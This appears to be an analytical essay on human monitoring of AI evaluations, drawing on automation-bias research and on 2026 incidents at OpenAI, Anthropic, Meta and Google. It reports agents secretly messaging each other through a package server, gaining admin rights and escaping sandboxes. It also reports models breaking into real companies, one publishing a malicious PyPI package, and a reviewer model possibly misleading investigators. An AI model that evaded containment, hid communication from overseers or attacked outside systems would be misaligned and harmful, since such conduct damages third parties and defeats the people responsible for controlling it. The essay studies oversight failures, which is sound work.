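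The pairs' advantage was also concentrated in the first eight of the 48 minutes. People working alone then checked slightly more as time went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. That is worrying for an overnight evaluation, although nobody knows whether the trend would continue that long. Although they checked less, people with partners reported feeling no less motivated or accountable than those working alone.

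The program in that experiment made no errors for people to catch, but Cymek's later *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined performance was no better than one person's. If someone working alone found 80 per cent of failures, each partner would find 60 per cent, and the two together would find 84 per cent if their misses were independent. Loafing on this scale can therefore cancel almost all the benefit of adding a second person.

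The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. They then monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs had an advantage. A laboratory could create the same expectation by recording who reviewed which alerts and later telling each reviewer what they had missed.

Other research on accountability is less consistent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80 per cent, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

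In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, regardless of their instructions, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable. If professionals already expect to answer for their work, requiring another signature may achieve little.

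### Circuit boards that a robot had already checked

In Cymek's 2016 and 2018 experiments, people monitored a program while doing other tasks. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, gave 42 students the single task of finding cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects, and were to correct its mistakes. The images were blurred except inside a small square that each student moved with the mouse, so the computer recorded how much of each board they had uncovered.

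The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the images, then missed five of the 24 in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high. The students with the robot apparently moved the square over the defects but paid less attention to what it showed. Similarly, a record that the security engineer opened every transcript and scrolled to the end wouldn't prove that he read them all properly.

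The finding comes from one laboratory, and not all similar experiments agree. In an earlier study by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people put cotton balls into gift bags as quickly and accurately with a robot partner as they did alone. Robohub reports that the students in the circuit-board study knew they were being watched and never worked directly with the robot. Cymek wants to repeat the test with skilled workers who use robots every day.

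The same experiment also provides the best argument for a monitor. Together, the robot and the student missed only 1.7 of 96 defects. Students working alone would have missed about 15 if they missed defects throughout at the same rate as they missed the five that the robot did not catch. By that estimate, adding the robot prevented more than a dozen misses, even though the students' inattention led to about one additional miss. The inattentive students still found two-thirds of the defects the robot missed.

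Most causes of team failure, such as loafing, embarrassment and deference, don't affect an automated monitor. It doesn't get tired, so it applies the same threshold at any hour, and it will send an alert even if the head of research has just said that the run looks fine.

But they can still affect the person who receives the alert. The *Greeneville*'s technician, for example, missed a warning figure on his own display. A monitor's consistency can also be a weakness. If its instructions wrongly list an address as permitted, it will let through every request to that address from all two hundred sandboxes, whereas a person might question one of them.

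### How many alerts for one real fault

When real faults are rare, most alerts are false even if the monitor is good. Let *b* be the share of transcripts that contain a real fault, *s* the share of those that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake. For each real fault that it flags, a reviewer has to clear

1 + *f*(1 − *b*) / (*s* × *b*)

alerts, including the real one. The table assumes that the monitor flags 90 per cent of real faults. The rates are illustrative, not measurements from a laboratory.

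| Transcripts with a real fault | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 | 12 | 112 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 112 | 1,112 |

A hacking evaluation probably belongs towards the right of the table, because much of what the model is supposed to do looks suspicious. Giving the monitor an accurate description of what the test permits could move it to the left. That would reduce the reviewer's workload far more than making the monitor more sensitive. With one fault in 10,000 transcripts and 1 per cent false alarms, raising the share of faults it flags from 90 to 99 per cent only reduces alerts per real fault from 112 to 102.

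Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 20,000 transcripts a day, two of which contain a real fault. If the monitor flags both and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, reviewers get about 202 alerts a day. At six minutes each, that is about 20 hours of work, or full-time work for two and a half people. A single reviewer working an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes per alert, unless the engineer raised the monitor's threshold to reduce the number of alerts.

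A higher threshold might cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent but flag only 60 per cent of real faults, leaving about 21 alerts a day. The reviewer could still catch more faults this way. Suppose he recognises half of the real faults among the alerts when he has to rush through 202, and 90 per cent when he has time to read 21. He would then catch 45 per cent of all faults with the sensitive monitor (0.9 × 0.5) and 54 per cent with the less sensitive one (0.6 × 0.9). Different assumptions about the reviewer could reverse this result, so the laboratory would need to measure how his accuracy changes with the number of alerts.

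Recent experiments don't provide that figure. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, studied how an aid's misses and false alarms affect how much people trust and depend on it during a simulated drone task. Trust is only indirect evidence of how many faults a reviewer catches, since Skitka's students doubted their aid and still relied on it.

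*Bias in the Loop* did measure how many errors people caught. Its 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and could accept each figure or flag it as incorrect. When participants had to correct each figure they flagged, they accepted more wrong ones. The laboratory's reviewer may face a similar imbalance if he can dismiss an alert with one click but has to write a justification for pausing a sandbox. Requiring a short reason for either choice would make dismissal less tempting, but it would also make each of the 202 alerts take longer to review.

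If the reviewer dismisses the one alert that mattered, he will look careless the next morning to everyone who reads it by itself, but he will have read it after more than a hundred harmless ones, with two minutes to review it. He had a duty to review the alert, but the people who set the threshold and decided that one reviewer was enough did much to cause the miss and may deserve more of the blame.

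## What OpenAI staff saw and decided before the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

On 27 June 2026, a security monitoring tool at OpenAI sent an alert. The staff who received it traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation, and found that the agents were leaving each other messages on a server that was only supposed to supply them with software. The staff on call then advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

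OpenAI staff noticed at least part of the activity three times before the breach, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but little followed. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write instead that the company missed multiple chances to spot it. Most of what is publicly known comes from OpenAI's technical report and its post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day. Both are the company's own account of its conduct, and they mention "an internal team" and "on-call" staff without saying who these people were or how many were involved.

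### Late May: one team sees the messages

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. In many of the training tasks, agents were supposed to have no internet access and no way to contact each other, but they shared a server that supplied software packages. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

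Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whether this team was running the training, watching it for safety problems or doing something else, so we can't tell whether anyone on it had a duty to act. A team in charge of the run could presumably have stopped it, but one that came across the messages while studying something else might only have been able to tell someone.

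The subheading of The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* claims that teams "failed to raise alarms". That is a reasonable guess, because the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board in July, but OpenAI doesn't say that teams failed to report it. The team may have told a manager who did nothing, or filed a report that nobody in security read. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. Some employees knew, but that could help the people who responded to an alert a month later only if somebody had told them.

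The team also seems to have seen only a small part of the activity. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, he thinks that catching this could have prevented the July breach, and Sydney Von Arx called it a "clear warning sign". There is no indication that anyone at OpenAI saw it at the time, so it is evidence of poor detection rather than of ignoring a known problem.

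Late May was probably the best time to step in. A training run, unlike an evaluation, can strengthen whatever the model is doing. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the breach while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. The company later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. Each week of inaction may have made the model more likely to communicate without authorisation again.

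### 27 June: an alert with an explanation

The tool had flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many connection points on a network to see which respond. When the responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, they also found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network.

The on-call staff had a clear duty to assess the alert, and they did. This was therefore not the simplest form of diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves the alert to somebody else.

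It is less clear who could stop the run. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping it wasn't required, but doesn't say whom they advised. If they had the authority to stop it themselves, they chose not to. If the decision belonged to the researcher running the evaluation, that researcher may have carried on because security had no objection, while the on-call staff thought they had only given an opinion. Responsibility could have diffused this way, since each would have had some reason to leave the decision to the other, but the word "advised" is weak evidence that it did.

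Tracing the sweep to a hacking evaluation, where attacks are normal, may also have reassured the staff too much. The activity could have come from that evaluation and still gone outside the test's boundary. The message board was fairly good evidence that it had, because these agents were supposed to work separately.

The responders may not have known how much access the agents had gained. The agents had obtained administrator rights on the package server only the day before, and OpenAI reports finding the unauthorised account on 5 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls the June alert the second one, but OpenAI doesn't say that the people who handled it knew about the May observation.

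How bad the decision was also depends on what other alerts the on-call staff received that month. If this was one of 40 similar alerts from hacking evaluations and the other 39 were harmless, many careful people would have let the run continue too. The decision is much harder to defend if sweeps of the company's own network were rare.

### 5 July: a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, the package server failed under heavy use by the agents. After another alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the company that develops the server software. This was a quick and seemingly competent response to a break-in.

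OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. The wording could mean that somebody mentioned the board but the leaders didn't grasp why it mattered. It is unclear whether the same responders handled both alerts. Rebuilding the server then wiped the board, so anyone who looked at the new server would have seen nothing unusual. The old messages may have survived in the preserved storage.

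OpenAI resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July. On 27 June, staff only had to let a run continue. This time somebody had to restart evaluations that had stopped, much as the *Deepwater Horizon* crew had to decide whether to go on after their pressure test. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what that person needed to see first. Fixing the vulnerability is a large part of the job when the intruder comes from outside the company, but here the intruders were models that OpenAI was about to run again on the same tasks.

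OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, less than 12 hours after the server came online. These may have been a warning before the restart. OpenAI doesn't identify who or what made the attempts, or say whether anybody noticed them at the time. Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board.

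### 11 to 20 July: two companies investigate one breach

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI doesn't report that any of its staff noticed at the time. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The staff who asked apparently didn't suspect their company's agents.

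At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool sent an alert about unusual use of credentials. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. According to OpenAI's timeline, in those five and a half hours agents read 956 stored secrets (including access keys), took control of a machine underlying the package server, and created a new administrator account.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

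OpenAI staff had traced two alerts to the same evaluation, 22 days apart, and made opposite decisions about stopping it. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The second alert may have looked worse, the events of 5 July may have made people more cautious, or someone with more authority may have taken part. Knowing the reason might clarify the June decision more than anything in the record does.

### Weighing the explanations

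The three failures to prevent further trouble may not share a cause. If each attempt by staff independently had a 50 per cent chance of halting the activity for good, all three would fail one time in eight. If the chance were 80 per cent, all three would fail less than 1 per cent of the time, and a shared cause would be more plausible. We don't know the real chance, partly because nobody has published the cases in which OpenAI staff stopped a run early and no breach followed.

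The best-supported explanation is that information didn't reach the people who needed it. Two groups had seen the message board before 5 July, but the leaders in charge of the response that day still didn't know about it, or didn't know why it mattered. This can happen even if everyone feels fully responsible for their own part. The May team could have handled its training run conscientiously, and the June responders their alert, without either group realising that the other had seen the same thing.

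A related explanation is that staff had no category for what they were seeing. OpenAI writes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional types of safety or security incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updates with later findings, OpenAI says it first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue". The response on 5 July fits this well, because responders repaired a server and nobody seems to have asked why the agents had attacked it. But novelty is also a convenient explanation for a company under investigation. OpenAI says it has spent years studying agents that cheat on their tasks, so at least part of the behaviour should have been familiar.

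Going by the outcome, staff clearly misjudged the severity on 27 June. OpenAI gives too little detail to establish whether that judgment was unreasonable given what they knew. The company's own verdict varies slightly, from conceding in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response to saying in the post that they "should have".

The evidence for unclear authority is mostly indirect. In the post, OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules weren't clear enough. But companies often promise clearer rules after an incident, whether or not confusion caused it.

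Diffusion of responsibility could also have contributed. The May team might have assumed that security staff could see the same messages, or the on-call staff might have left the decision to whoever ran the evaluation. Diffusion would be a cause only if somebody knew about the problem, believed that others could deal with it, and held back for that reason. OpenAI doesn't report what any employee expected colleagues to do, so its report neither establishes diffusion as a cause nor rules it out.

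A September *New York Times* article, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

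If this is accurate, two employees noticed a problem, felt responsible for it and reported it to executives who could act, which is the opposite of diffusion of responsibility. The executives then decided how to respond. But the employees spoke anonymously, and their warning was about monitoring in general, so it doesn't show that any executive knew about the message board. Two emails are also far from enough to support Marcus's conclusion that OpenAI should replace its management. Still, OpenAI has since acknowledged that it wasn't running its monitors of models' reasoning on the evaluations that led to the breach, which makes the employees' concern look well founded.

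Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that words like "rogue" direct investigators towards the models' behaviour and away from management's decisions. Talk of diffusion of responsibility can similarly direct attention towards the employees who saw something and away from somebody else's decision to run a hacking evaluation without those monitors.

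### Records that could settle it

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident independently, but OpenAI describes their work as an assessment of the models' behaviour, so it is unlikely to fill that gap. An investigator who wanted to tell the explanations apart would need at least these records:

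- From late May, the internal team's messages about what it had seen, any report it filed, and the names of those who received it.
- From 27 June, the on-call log, the name of whoever received the advice, and the rules then in force on who could stop an evaluation.
- From 5 to 7 July, evidence of whether responders had opened the June record, and the approval for the restart.

A message such as "security must already be on this" would be direct evidence of diffusion. If the May team had reported the board and a manager had told it to carry on, that would be strong evidence against diffusion as the explanation for what the team did. Interviews would help less, because people may not know that the presence of others affected them. Darley and Latané's students may not have known either.

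OpenAI could also take a year of alerts of similar seriousness and compare those that went to one named person with those that went to a large group. If the single recipients acted more often or sooner, diffusion of responsibility would become a more plausible explanation for how the company handles alerts in general, though not necessarily for what happened on 27 June.

Outsiders may obtain some of these records. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual state attorneys general, including California's, who has served a subpoena. Advisers cited in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) think even a full account of the response would not settle which standards and governance the whole industry should adopt.

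### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI announced changes to how it escalates concerns about dangerous activity and how it stops that activity. Some were already in place, while others were still in development.

| Change | Gap it addresses | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Severity levels that set out which behaviour staff must escalate and how they must respond | Staff had no category for the message board and may have underrated it | Where the levels lie, because OpenAI was still developing them |
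| A protocol for escalating what monitors or employees detect | What the May team saw didn't reach the leaders | Whether employees outside security will know when to use it |
| A list of teams that must take part in a response | Knowledge stayed in separate groups | Which person in each team answers for it |
| Stated rights to pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Nobody has said who made the final decision on 27 June or approved the restart on 7 July | Who holds each right |
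| Monitoring of models' reasoning, with a page at any hour for the most severe alerts | These monitors weren't running on the July evaluations | How many pages staff will receive |
| A pause if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | The run continued after the June alert | What counts as a false alarm |
| Automatic termination if nobody responds to a page (planned) | An alert could go unanswered | How long the system will wait |

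In the announcement, OpenAI says it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If the safety, security and research teams are paged about one of the most severe alerts and can't "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that it is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Responders can also end an experiment sooner.

When people are unsure, the new pause rule requires somebody to make a case for continuing the evaluation, rather than for stopping it as they had to in June. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets, if the alert had counted as severe and had paged the teams immediately.

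The rule might still have failed on 27 June. The sweep was real, so on a strict reading of "false positive" the teams would have had to pause the run. But the on-call staff could also have called the alert false because a hacking test is expected to produce such activity, then closed it and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI could prevent this by defining a false positive as an alert about activity that someone has shown to be within the test's boundary.

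The rule also gives three teams the same duty. If security waits for the researchers to explain the activity, and the researchers wait for security to judge how dangerous it is, the half-hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. The promised decision rights would solve this only if they require one named person to act when the time runs out. OpenAI has promised to specify which teams must be involved, but that alone would not make one person responsible.

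Round-the-clock paging may matter more than it seems, because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends. The 5 July alert came the day after a national holiday, and the 19 July alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI doesn't say whether fewer people were available or whether this affected any decision.

Automatic termination would stop an evaluation when nobody responds to a page. Somebody responded on each of those dates, but it is still a sensible safeguard. Like Toyota's production line, the evaluation would stop by default, so it would not continue just because a responder was asleep. Automatic termination would not have helped with the June decision, because a responder who answers the page but misjudges the problem can still keep the evaluation running.

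Staff with the authority to stop a run also need a way to find and stop it. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July, but it didn't report until 23 July that all work involving the family of research models was shut down, and it found another version still running on 29 July. The company is therefore building a tool that lets responders find and halt evaluations across the organisation by the type of work, agent or task.

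### The new rules in the autumn

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the company's expanded monitoring. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. OpenAI ran this test itself, and no independent validation has been published. It also seems to have counted from a later escape than the first, because in the August timeline, agents reached the internet more than three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face.

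A replay can show whether a monitor would have sent an alert, but not how people would have responded. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, much earlier than the one in the replay, and the evaluation continued.

An incident in September is a better test because real people had to respond. A model in a training run found a way to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. This response was much faster and more cautious than the one in June. But it came only two months after the breach, when staff had every reason to take such an alert seriously, so it doesn't show how they will respond after a year of mostly false alarms. The reported times also don't measure how long it took to stop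 the run, which the pause rule is supposed to limit.

The monitoring system may now be able to stop some activity by itself. According to *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, an account of the October post by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина, the system can automatically halt affected work in critical cases until someone has investigated. This goes further than termination when nobody answers, because the system wouldn't have to wait for a person. In August, OpenAI had described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal.

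By November, OpenAI had also changed its requirements for moving a model from research to internal use, and from there to public release. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires a safety review before each step and no longer allows live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. Someone presumably approved going forward on 7 July too, but that approval must now follow a stated review. The company adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. That wording leaves unclear whether either body can block a step that the people running the project want to take. Reviews between stages also can't replace decisions during a stage, such as whether to stop an evaluation on a Saturday in June.

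## Responsibility divided between laboratories, contractors and outside evaluators

The staff who handled the alerts before the Hugging Face breach apparently all worked for OpenAI, so its management could have told all of them what to check and whom to notify. In several other incidents in 2026, one company built the test environment and another supplied the model, and nobody had authority over both.

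*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 paper by the American political theorist Dennis Thompson, describes the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people or bodies contributed. Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a policy that each can truthfully say he decided only a small part of it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that may punish someone who couldn't have known what was going wrong. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that overlooks what individuals did. Thompson would ask whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

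The problem of many hands is the difficulty of deciding afterwards who can fairly be held to account, while diffusion of responsibility concerns what people feel and do at the time. Either can occur without the other. Blame for the *McCain* collision could fall on the console's designers, the Navy's training, the captain or the sailors at the controls, but nobody on the bridge was leaving the problem to a colleague. On the *Greeneville*, it is easy to identify who failed to brief the watch, but the officer of the deck attributed the omission partly to the senior officers standing around him.

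When a laboratory and a contractor share an evaluation, the laboratory's engineer may leave checking the network to the contractor who built it, while the contractor assumes that the laboratory will test any environment it puts its models in. If a model then gets out of the environment, each company can truthfully say that the other could have prevented it.

### An open path to the internet

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs for signs that its own models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. All six runs involved environments from Irregular, a company that builds and hosts hacking tests for AI laboratories. Irregular is based in Tel Aviv and has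 about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment did. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real company's database. In another run, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the sixth run, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

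Anthropic attributes the open path to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but also says that neither company knew the path was open. These statements don't fit together well. A misunderstanding suggests that the companies had different ideas about what the environment should allow or who would seal it, whereas a setting that nobody knew about could be one engineer's slip. A second check would have caught a slip, but if the companies disagreed about what the environment was for, each could have checked it against its own idea and found nothing wrong.

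Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* doesn't settle the matter. Irregular says it "unintentionally" made internet access available, and adds that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. It normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but this website was little known and the check missed it. Irregular also says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can't leave much time to inspect each environment.

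Anthropic says it could have helped to test every route to the internet beforehand, monitor the logs during the run, and read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It says both companies could have done more, but doesn't say which had agreed to do what. Checking the isolation may have been nobody's job, or each company may have thought it was the other's. There would be reason to suspect diffusion of responsibility only in the second case.

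A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was more specific about the company's own part. In it, Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment and that its security work had overlooked third-party evaluations above all. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. If the sample covers a share *s* of all runs, the chance that it includes at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶. That is about 26 per cent for a 5 per cent sample and 47 per cent for a 10 per cent sample. The reviewing program would still have to classify any such transcript correctly.

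Irregular emphasises that this is hard to recognise. The models went astray in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs already full of attacks that the test permitted. This is a fair point about monitoring, but there was an easier way to find the fault. Anyone who had started the environment without a model and tried to open an outside web page would have found the open path on the first attempt.

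### Four laboratories, one contractor

Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from Irregular's environment, and that one of them had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Irregular also notified Meta and Google. The other three laboratories therefore seem to have learned of the problem because Anthropic searched its own records. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the laboratories then disclosed the problem separately, with Google last.

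Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed those systems. Google confirmed break-ins by its Gemini model only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* reports that Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details found in public code. Google says the model stopped each time after identifying the company as real.

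| Laboratory | Who built the environment | Who had to verify its isolation | Who watched the runs | How the laboratory described responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | Unclear, though both companies could have | Anthropic generally reviewed a sample afterwards; Irregular's part is unclear | It would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | The environment was misconfigured, and OpenAI would review its own approach to outside testing |
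| Meta | Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" gave the model access |
| Google | Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | The model had done no damage, so Google saw no need for a public statement |

In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes from CNN, Meta attributed the cause entirely to the contractor. Irregular replied that this was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed (Attack of the Fanboy, *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*). These statements can both be true, but neither addresses Meta's own decisions. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised questions about how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during tests, its containment, and its detection of unusual activity.

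Anthropic's promise to act as if it alone were responsible concerns who will fix the problems, not who is to blame. It has some appeal as a rule for future tests, because if the laboratory and the contractor each acted as though nobody else would check an environment, it would be checked twice. The promise is less useful for working out what went wrong, since a company can accept responsibility for everything without identifying any decision it should have made differently.

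Anthropic has also changed its explanation of the incidents, which affects where the blame falls. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which apparently believed that the real internet was part of the simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs. Its researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the package, from points in the original transcript, with changes that made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

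Anthropic trained the model, so Irregular can't be to blame for that tendency. But Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been sealed. If so, the harm required both an open path and a model that would use it, and fixing either one would have prevented it. Neither company's share of the blame therefore reduces the other's.

The two companies' accounts also differ on how widespread the problem was. Irregular says it originated in a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says that each of the three incidents it reported in July involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the scenario with the unlucky name, which it discusses in detail. An expert quoted by The Record complained that Irregular gave no dates, named nobody who would carry out the fixes, and offered no way to verify them: "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside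 reader." Thompson's questions are about individuals, and nobody outside these companies can ask them while only the companies have been named.

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by comparison, a single organisation set up the environment, monitored it and could stop it. According to OpenAI, AISI started the evaluation on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. Models from OpenAI and another laboratory then acted outside the intended boundary, for instance by registering accounts with real online services. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI also made mistakes. It hadn't told the agents what they could use the internet for, and it didn't tell OpenAI about the problem until 3 August. But nobody disputes that these mistakes were AISI's, and the staff who noticed the problem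 could end the test without another organisation's agreement.

Laboratories and contractors have since tried to divide the work more clearly. Irregular intends to document each test's setup and assumptions jointly with its customers. OpenAI said it would review how it and its testing partners agree on scope, isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. Anthropic has gone furthest, asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. Before a run, the partner should have the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable. During the run, a monitor that has been given the test's scope should alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes outside that scope.

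The practice that most directly addresses the July incidents is also the vaguest about who carries it out: "This configuration should be verified before every evaluation begins." Anthropic presumably means that the partner should verify it, since the practices are commitments by partners. Anthropic doesn't say whether its own staff will repeat the check or ask to see the result. If they do neither, Anthropic will again depend on a contractor's assurance that the environment is sealed.

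### Three investigators at OpenAI

Contractors like Irregular do part of the laboratory's work. Other outsiders examine that work, and what they can find depends on the terms the laboratory sets. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach by METR and Redwood Research is the best-documented example.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details the terms of their investigation. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards of May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models and the test, including one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were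 out of scope. The investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, but their job did not include establishing who had let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They worked with about 285 transcripts on the first two visits and received a much fuller set on the third, bringing the total to about 1,300. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan of a single two-day visit, the investigators would have seen only about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually reviewed. They got the rest because they pointed out what was missing and OpenAI chose to invite them back.

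OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were far too long for three people to cover in six days. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. Using one copy of a model to review the conduct of another is close to the high dependence that Swain and Guttmann warned about.

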